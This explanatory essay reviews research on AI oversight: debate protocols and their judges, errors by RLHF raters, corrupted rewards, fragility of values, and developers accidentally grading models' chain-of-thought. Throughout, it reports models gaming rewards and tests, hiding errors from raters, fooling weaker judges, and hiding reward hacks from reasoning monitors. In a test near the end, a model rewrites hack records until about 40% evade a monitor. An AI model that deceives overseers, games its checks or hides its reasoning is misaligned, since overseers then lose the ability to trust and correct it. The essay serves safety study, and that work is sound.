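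1. Alice, the prover, says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims.
3. These probabilities imply a new probability for the claim itself. If it differs from Bob's old one in the direction that Alice named, she earns an amount proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
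4. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, where the stakes are higher.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimate. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob's first estimate favours her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's claims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This fits his view that x is not prime, so Alice cannot catch him in an inconsistency. Whichever range she picks, its claim is probably true, and the 90% probability Bob gave it is then only ten points too low. If she splits that range into ten again, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice can gain very little because she does not know where the factor is either.

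Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists for every strategy of Alice's, and that he needs only moderately more computation than she does if the number of subclaims, q, is small. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

### Why the honest prover needs a stable argument

Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose the main claim needs all ten subclaims, and all ten are true. Bob again says that one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. He has then denied the main claim outright, although the probability he gives each subclaim is only ten percentage points too low.

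Honest Alice therefore needs an argument that does not depend on every part being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, the main claim has at most a probability ρε of coming out wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. The value is lower for the claim that most of twelve studies support a drug, when in fact eight do. To overturn that claim, Bob has to cast doubt on two of the eight. If he spreads the doubt evenly across the eight, his probability for each is off by 25 percentage points, so ρ is 4 and his error is easier to expose.

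Stability also determines how many debates training requires. For debates of depth d, developers need on the order of ρ^d debates before they get a useful signal. At depth five, that is about 1,000 debates for the argument from studies and 100,000 for the argument in which everything must hold.

Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she raises. If she can, and her argument is stable, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob.

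The half of the theorem that limits a dishonest Alice's reward needs neither condition. Whatever she does, some Bob holds her average reward to that same minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. So if the only argument for the true answer is unstable, Bob can defeat it. Alice's reward then stays below the level that a stable honest argument would reach, and the developers can see that training has failed. They get no usable answer, but the protocol has not rewarded a false one. Stability is thus a fail-safe assumption, but when it doesn't hold, some questions stay unanswered even though both debaters know the answer.

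Other assumptions here can fail dangerously. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. Training still has to find him, which is a weaker form of the perfect optimization assumption. Bob has to be close to the best response to one particular Alice, rather than see through every possible argument.

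Such a condition is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the present authors found and fixed the mistake. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

### How much the result changes

Beth Barnes commented on the original version of the protocol under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that presented it to other researchers. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. For Barnes, the problem had always been how to accept long honest arguments, since a protocol can be safe by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. Barnes also thought the new protocol did not solve the examples from 2020.

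Barnes saw two remaining hopes, that obfuscation might be rare in practice or that someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. For example, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a lemma in a primality proof is right, but nobody can quickly tell which range contains a factor. A protocol that could use this difference could safely accept some long, fragile arguments.

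Irving agreed with this comment. The post had already acknowledged that the result leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. It offers one way to get them, which is to collect enough independent pieces of evidence for the same claim, but someone then has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, suggested that the result should still be news to people who had thought obfuscation threatened safety as well as usefulness. That seems right, and it is compatible with what Barnes wrote, because the theorem changes what happens when an argument is unstable and Barnes's doubt is about how often arguments will be unstable.

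In the same discussion, Irving added the condition that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

### Do real judges do better after a debate?

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy. In a consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, and the experimenters make sure that this answer is right only half of the time (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which stronger AI consultants made the judges less accurate.

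*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the exchange and chose again. By design, about half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. The AI judges in this table were not given such a belief.

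| Judge and protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The drops for consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the other changes are statistically significant. Debate helped people where consultancy did not. Still, a judge who is wrong 42% of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, is far from the judge assumed in the theorems. Judges' confidence helps somewhat in separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones. In a larger pool of human judges, the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

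The results for AI judges fit an older pattern. According to the review by Carro and colleagues, debate helps when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge cannot see, but helps much less reliably when the judge has the same information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system. In all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

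Style can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits the extra weight judges give to whatever they hear first. These tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to show an effect for any single tactic. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point estimate applies to tactics already selected for effectiveness. Training a system to win debates would select for tactics in a similar way.

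### Training on the verdicts

Most of these experiments used models not trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote solutions and the judge rated them. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong, and the judge kept roughly its initial reliability for much longer.

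Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up as training continued, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. When they made the judge even weaker, the model learned to fool it sooner, but another round of debate offset this.

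In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce systems that exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this one. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie therefore depends partly on the rules of the debate.

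In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the prover-estimator protocol on questions about long texts. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the equilibrium in the theory and what training finds, which the existence proof does not rule out. However, both players were copies of a model with about a billion parameters, and the prover received at most 20 updates, so the failure is weak evidence about larger systems with more training.

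None of these experiments were designed to measure how often obfuscated arguments arise. Irving thinks most work since 2020 has been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer experiments that use well-trained, deeply engaged judges and test whether debate finds the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

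## Human feedback: judges who see everything and cannot be misled

In a debate, the judge hears from an opponent who has a reason to point out flaws, but raters in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) judge answers without that help. Training pushes the model towards answers that score highly with a reward model, which is trained to predict the raters' judgments, so it favours answers that look good to raters, whether or not they are good.

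### What each method assumes about the overseer

RLHF does not need raters who never slip. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the usual assumption as a formula. If two behaviours a and b are really worth G(a) and G(b), the rater prefers a with probability

σ(β(G(a) − G(b))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and β measures how reliable the rater is. With β = 1, a rater picks a behaviour that is better by 2 about 88% of the time, and tosses a coin between two equally good ones. A developer with unlimited comparisons could run this formula backwards, recover the difference in value between any two behaviours from the percentages, and so find the best behaviour. The assumption thus allows random mistakes but no systematic ones. The rater must see everything that affects the value of a behaviour, and must never consistently prefer the worse of two.

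The assumption that raters see everything and cannot be misled is hard to believe when the work is too difficult for them. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is meant to keep the overseer more capable than the model. A human splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers then train a stronger model to imitate this team of human and copies, or to win its approval. Copies of the stronger model assist the human in the next round.

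Amplification still relies on the human to choose the right subquestions and combine the answers correctly. It also relies on the assistants, which are copies of the model, so if the model has learned to mislead people, they have too. Even unintended errors can multiply from round to round. Suppose each question has ten parts, the assistants get 1% of parts wrong, and one wrong part spoils the whole answer. The team is then wrong about 10% of the time. If the next model is only as accurate as that team, and its copies answer the parts of harder questions, the next team is wrong 63% of the time. A human who notices bad answers can prevent this, so the method needs people to catch errors faster than the rounds multiply them. The safety case for debate needs a comparable claim about its human input.

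### When the reward signal is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what happens when the reward an agent observes may be wrong. In its model, every state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns the first into the second. In one example, an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game from the game's score circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. This earned a high observed reward, but the agent lost every race. The model also covers bugs in grading programs and deceived supervisors.

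Everitt and colleagues first prove that, without some limit on the corruption, no agent can do well in every world. They measure performance by regret, the shortfall compared with an agent that knew the truth, and show that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For any world, there is a mirror world in which a true reward of r is 1 − r instead, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and if it earns 0.8 per step in one, it earns 0.2 in the other. More data of the same kind cannot help, because both worlds produce the same data.

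They then made the problem much easier by assuming that the designers have certified some states as free of corruption, that at most q of the others are corrupt, that good states are common, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still end up with nearly the worst possible regret, and so can one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, which is roughly the remedy of the off-switch game. The second agent fails because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is false.

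Other sources of data can fix this by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then shows the maximum reward. If the robot can ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower, it can discover the fault. They prove that the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a certified state or from more than 2q states, where at most q of the reports are wrong and so the majority is right. Careful human evaluations in the laboratory could meet the first condition, and stories about what people value could meet the second. Watching a person act may meet neither, since it mostly tells the agent about states that are easy to reach.

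This repair suits faults that depend on where the agent is, such as the sensor's. A rater has the same blind spot whether the agent is in the kitchen or the laboratory, and if every report is wrong in the same way, the majority is wrong too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably need a different analysis.

### Raters who see only the log

Lang and colleagues provide part of that analysis. Their raters know what they want and reason sensibly, but see only some of what happened.

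In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install a second program. The rater sees only a log. The driver alone is worth 1, and both programs together are worth 11. If the second installation fails and the log shows the error, the outcome is worth −4. If the agent has switched off error messages, a failure doesn't appear in the log, and the outcome is worth −5 because people dislike hidden failures. A log that doesn't mention the second program could mean that the agent stopped after the driver or that it hid a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that such a log hides a failure, it looks worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

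If the second installation succeeds half of the time, the agent's options compare as follows.

| After installing the driver | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Try, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Hiding errors looks best to the rater but is worse than showing them, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. This can happen even if the rater is not gullible, because hiding errors is rewarded unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

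An overly suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop, and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors shown is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing.

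Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Assuming that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, they prove that at least one of these problems occurs whenever the best-looking behaviour looks better than the truly best behaviour but is actually worse.

Developers may be able to correct for some of what raters cannot see by modelling what raters believe. In four small tests with a simulated rater, standard training never produced the best behaviour. Training that was given exactly what the rater would believe on seeing each log produced it in three tests, once by luck. It failed in the fourth, a version of the installation example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Comparing logs therefore cannot reveal how much the rater minds the switching off,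 however many comparisons are made.

### What happened with real raters

The best-known real case dates from 2017 and involved a simulated robot hand. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it in a collection of surprising machine learning results. People watched video clips and judged in which one the hand came closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, and the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The developers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The raters' values were fine, and the fix was to give them more information, as the model of Lang and colleagues would suggest.

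A person rating a language model's answer may see the whole answer and still miss its errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured raters' errors before and after the models' RLHF training. They used two models with about seven billion parameters each, very small by current standards. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

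Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were correct. For the reading questions, they tried one reward model trained on ratings of this task and another trained on general chatbot preferences.

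| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely rose. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs the models wrote after training, so they did not seem to have become lazier. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often.

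These numbers are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found what they regard as major bugs. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may account for much of the result. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

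Another limitation of the programming result, which Wen and colleagues disclose, is that it did not use a reward model trained on human ratings. Instead, they rewarded programs for passing their two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The rewards agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), but programs written to pass two easy tests are not typical programs.

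So the table is poor evidence about how much RLHF worsens raters' judgement. The criticism applies less to the error rates from before RLHF, which were already high. On the reading questions, raters were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This fits the consultancy results of Carro and colleagues, in which human judges did no better than chance.

In a baseline run by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned to fool a weaker model acting as its judge. This is stronger evidence that training can exploit an overseer, at least when the overseer is an AI. But a fixed AI judge may have weaknesses that people do not share, so neither experiment can establish how large the effect is for human raters in a realistic training run.

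### A nearly perfect copy of human values

Better raters would reduce these errors. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a small remaining error could still be disastrous. They assume that developers have a training process no real developer has, one that guarantees the agent's values are close to human values across all possible states. The agent then optimizes the world, and as its power grows, it puts more probability on the states it values most.

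Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if unlimited power drives the average human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and optimization method. They also study partial catastrophes, where the average human value ends up at or below some chosen level η.

In the simplest setting, the world has finitely many states, and training guarantees that the agent and the humans disagree on at most a fraction β of them. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches.

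| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four and will choose the crash. If people consider some states better than others but none perfect, catastrophic values can pass any test that allows the agent to be wrong about even one state. With 20 switches, the agent would have to be right about all of the roughly one million settings. If people consider some states perfect, the test can be a little looser. The agent's values are then catastrophic only if they are wrong about every perfect state and also about a terrible state, at least when people assign three or more different values.

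In a second version, the state of the world varies continuously, and so do the values that people and the agent assign to it. Training guarantees that, for a state sampled from a continuous distribution, the agent's value differs from the human value by more than α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, an agent with catastrophic values can still meet this guarantee. The proof constructs such values by adding a narrow spike to the human values at the state people like least. Sampling almost never lands on the spike, but a powerful optimizer would steer toward that state.

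A third version guarantees that the agent cares about everything people care about and always prefers more of each good thing, other things being equal. Only its trade-offs between these things may be wrong. A restaurant agent might care about both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers, and still serve as many bad meals as possible. The agent will at least choose an option where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. If the possible outcomes are bounded, a partial catastrophe at level η is possible exactly when people value some such option at η or less. Developers can therefore check whether they would accept every one of these options. If they would, errors in the trade-offs would be tolerable.

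These theorems show that bad value functions can pass the test, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say the function with the spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They also let optimizing power grow without limit, a form of perfect optimization, whereas a weaker optimizer might never find the spike.

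### Optimizing less

They base their case for limiting optimization on that last point. They suggest designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-rated fraction of options instead of taking the top one. They add that such a system might be easier to correct once people notice a mistake, whereas an agent that maximizes its own values might try to get around the correction.

Everitt and colleagues had already calculated how much this can help. Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one of them is corrupt, at least a tenth have a reward of 0.9 or more, at least a twentieth have 0.95 or more, and so on. A quantilizer that picks at random among states with an observed reward of at least 0.968 has about 32 to choose from. At most one of these is corrupt, so their average true reward is at least about 0.94. Under the same conditions, an agent that chose the state with the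 highest observed reward could get almost no true reward.

The calculation depends on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones. In the railway example, picking at random from the two settings the agent ranks highest yields 0.45 on average for the humans, because one of the two is the crash, while picking from all four yields 0.5. Limiting optimization also works less well when good options are rare, for example when only one design in a million works. To find that design, a quantilizer must sample from a very small top fraction, and one overrated design can then make up much of that fraction.

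### Would a bounded error be enough?

One can reply that nobody needs a perfect judge, and that it is enough if the judge's systematic error has a limit. There is a short proof of this. Let f be the true value and g the judged value, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If x is the option with the highest judged value and y is the best option in truth, then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ f(y) − 2ε.

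With ε = 0.05, the choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best one, however powerful the optimizer. Lang and colleagues similarly prove that if comparisons leave no ambiguity about what raters want, a small error in the developers' model of raters' beliefs causes only a small error in the values the developers infer.

This is compatible with the fragility theorems because the bound has to hold for every option the optimizer can reach. The agent at the railway was wrong by 1.0 about a single setting. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a small maximum error but decided against it because all their introductory examples violate that assumption. The reply is mathematically correct, but whether it applies to a given system has to be measured.

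Average agreement between raters and the truth on ordinary outputs would not answer that question. If a developer checks 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and finds no large rater errors, the developer can be 95% confident that raters make large errors on fewer than about one in 1,000 outputs of that kind. But the errors on those rare outputs could be any size, and training may make such outputs common.

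A more demanding test would check requirements that the developers did not train on. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) replaces a single objective with many specific requirements, each with its own test cases and pass mark. A driving model then cannot make up for hitting rare obstacles by imitating human drivers more closely on wide roads. The developers hold back some requirements and check whether the model meets those too. In the simplest version of the method, they need about 3,500 fresh requirements and 70,000 fresh examples to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse the model does on the full range of requirements than on the ones it trained on. The 0.1 refers to the average squared shortfall, which can still hide a single severe failure. The paper also leaves open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

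To support the bounded-error reply for a real system, developers would need to measure raters' errors on the trained model's outputs, after at least as much optimization as they plan to use. A slower, better-informed panel would grade the same outputs. Developers would then report the share of bad outputs that raters approve, the size of the worst errors, and how both change as training continues. The basic design of Wen and colleagues would work for this if the training code were sound. Lang and colleagues mention a variant that takes less effort, mixing a few evaluations based on full information with many ordinary ones. All such tests need some other way to tell which outputs are good. Mathematics problems with known answers provide a way, but amplification is meant for tasks on which even a slow and careful panel may be wrong.

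## A training rule broken by accident: penalties on a model's written reasoning

Raters who see only a model's answers miss many of its errors. Since late 2024, many models have written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can search this text, usually with the help of a second model, for signs that the first model is cheating on its task.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all try to follow the rule that nothing in training should reward or penalize a model's written reasoning. All three have disclosed that they broke this rule by accident. These are failures of faithful implementation, meaning that the training runs did not follow a rule that may well be sound.

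### Why developers read the reasoning but do not grade it

Developers most often look for reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by getting unfinished code to pass its tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of cases of one such hack, while a monitor also given the reasoning caught 95%. In its summary of the research, OpenAI said the models often stated their intent so plainly that they wrote "Let's hack".

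If developers penalize a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and training rewards both equally. When the OpenAI researchers tried such a penalty, the model cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating.

Ungraded reasoning is also incomplete. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News. So even without grading, a clean transcript doesn't prove good behaviour. The rule protects the admissions that models do write down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that this source of evidence may be fragile and urged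 developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

### Google's accident

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and no production model came out of it. Over the course of training,

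- words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning;
- signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more common;
- the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who measured only how often the model wrote about shortcuts would have thought the penalty was working, since a model that took fewer shortcuts would also write about them less. Google could tell whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts or only writing about them less because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions, that did not depend on the model's written reasoning.

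A rough calculation shows how misleading the first number is. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of hacking means 26% more hacks, or 126 at the end. Silent hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking there stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although the evidence is a single pair of runs. The result resembles the 2025 experiment, but the effect was partial, since nearly two thirds of the hacks still showed up in the reasoning at the end.

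This assumption can fail unnoticed. When someone breaks the rule, the monitor keeps running and reports fewer problems, so its results give no reason to investigate.

### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) clarifying that it still did not train on its models' reasoning. Four months later, in a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought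 it plausible that the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down had been affected to some extent.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) lists two more incidents. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of the training samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this. Readers' comments under the post report that two later models were also affected, with 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

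In the same post, Redwood, an AI safety research group, applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI's models often described their intent to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard to protect the reasoning. OpenAI later built a system to detect graders that could see the reasoning, ran it on past training runs and found some. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts during training. So reasoning that looks candid is poor evidence that a developer kept the rule.

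### Can a small exposure be harmless?

OpenAI concluded that its accident was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a reader can detect particular aspects of a model's behaviour, stayed fairly constant through the affected training. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI reran the training and found the score unaffected. In separate experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose, and the properties it measured did not change. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to such grading than the accident had in any released model.

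This need not conflict with Google's result, because exposing the reasoning to a grader matters only if it changes the score. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model that discussed one was likely to lose reward, but a grader that checks whether a spreadsheet adds up may ignore the reasoning. One commenter on Redwood's post made this argument in Anthropic's defence, since the affected tasks seemed to be ones where only the result counts. Others replied that a grader may well mark down a stated intention to cheat, even when its main job is to check the result. Anthropic's account gives this reply some support, because in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score by learned judgement and may be influenced by anything in the text.

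Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop writing such statements without any visible change in the average grades or the monitorability score. Training runs are also so large that a tiny fraction of one can exceed an entire academic experiment. If the run had ten trillion tokens, and the reasoning influenced 1% of the affected grader's scores, those scores would still cover 1.5 billion tokens.

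Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed statements of this kind. Even if it had, Redwood expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts at damaging actions. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and this loss could spread because developers train new models partly on the outputs of old ones.

Exposure fell sharply between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but according to a comment under Redwood's first post, tests of covert behaviour and monitorability showed no significant change. This suggests that exposure at the 8% level has little effect, although the models differ in other ways too. According to the same comment, Opus 4.8 had less control over the wording of its reasoning than any Anthropic model in some time, which would be expected if the exposure had a small effect.

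Anthropic's safety argument in the Mythos update was also less vulnerable to the accident than it might have been, because it relied on the claim that the model cannot do long chains of reasoning about something without writing about it. Anthropic had little confidence in the stronger claim that any frontier model describes its reasoning completely and accurately. As partial support for the weaker claim, it replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and performance did not drop, so the original wording did not contain hidden useful content. Redwood thinks accidental grading mostly changes what a model chooses to write down, and has less effect on what it can do without writing.

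But the weaker claim may not hold for later models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this lack of control as reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* gave a worse outlook. Better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, and reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can give models more control over the steps they do write. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, even if nobody makes a mistake.

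### What a safety case would have to show

OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. A safety case that depends on reading a model's reasoning needs evidence that nobody graded that reasoning during training. Anthropic's experience shows that a written policy against grading it is not enough.

The most direct evidence is a record of exactly what each piece of reward code received. Redwood Research suggests that a person who knew what to look for could have read 100 randomly chosen inputs. If a fraction f of episodes is affected, the chance of finding at least one affected episode in that sample is 1 − (1 − f)^100.

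| Accident | Share affected | Chance that 100 samples reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | under 0.01% | under 1% |

A few hours of reading would almost certainly have revealed the largest error. The auditor would need about 30,000 samples, and software to check them, to have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of episodes.

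Redwood proposes an automated check that changes the reasoning in a finished episode, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the reward changes. This tests the connection between the model and the reward code, much as testers of verified software concentrate on the boundary between proved and unproved parts. The check could miss a grader that reacts only to rare statements. A developer could avoid this weakness by removing the reasoning before any reward code runs, and could test the removal by planting a harmless marker in the reasoning and confirming that no grader receives it. This test should run again whenever someone adds a training task. Redwood speculates that Anthropic had many groups building tasks in parallel and nobody responsible for this rule across all of them. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

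The safety case also has to define what counts as grading. Some of the examples Anthropic used to train Mythos Preview came from earlier models and had passed through filters that had access to the reasoning. As Redwood Research points out, rewards for final answers can also change how a model reasons, and this may matter more than a small accident. Training could therefore put considerable pressure on a model's reasoning even if no reward code read it, so the developer would also need to test the finished model's monitorability.

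Other parts of a safety case may depend on a similar rule. Anthropic tested the monitor that watches its training runs by having Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacks to make them harder to detect. After Mythos Preview made repeated attempts with feedback from the monitor, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. If it accidentally did, the 40% figure would be much more relevant.

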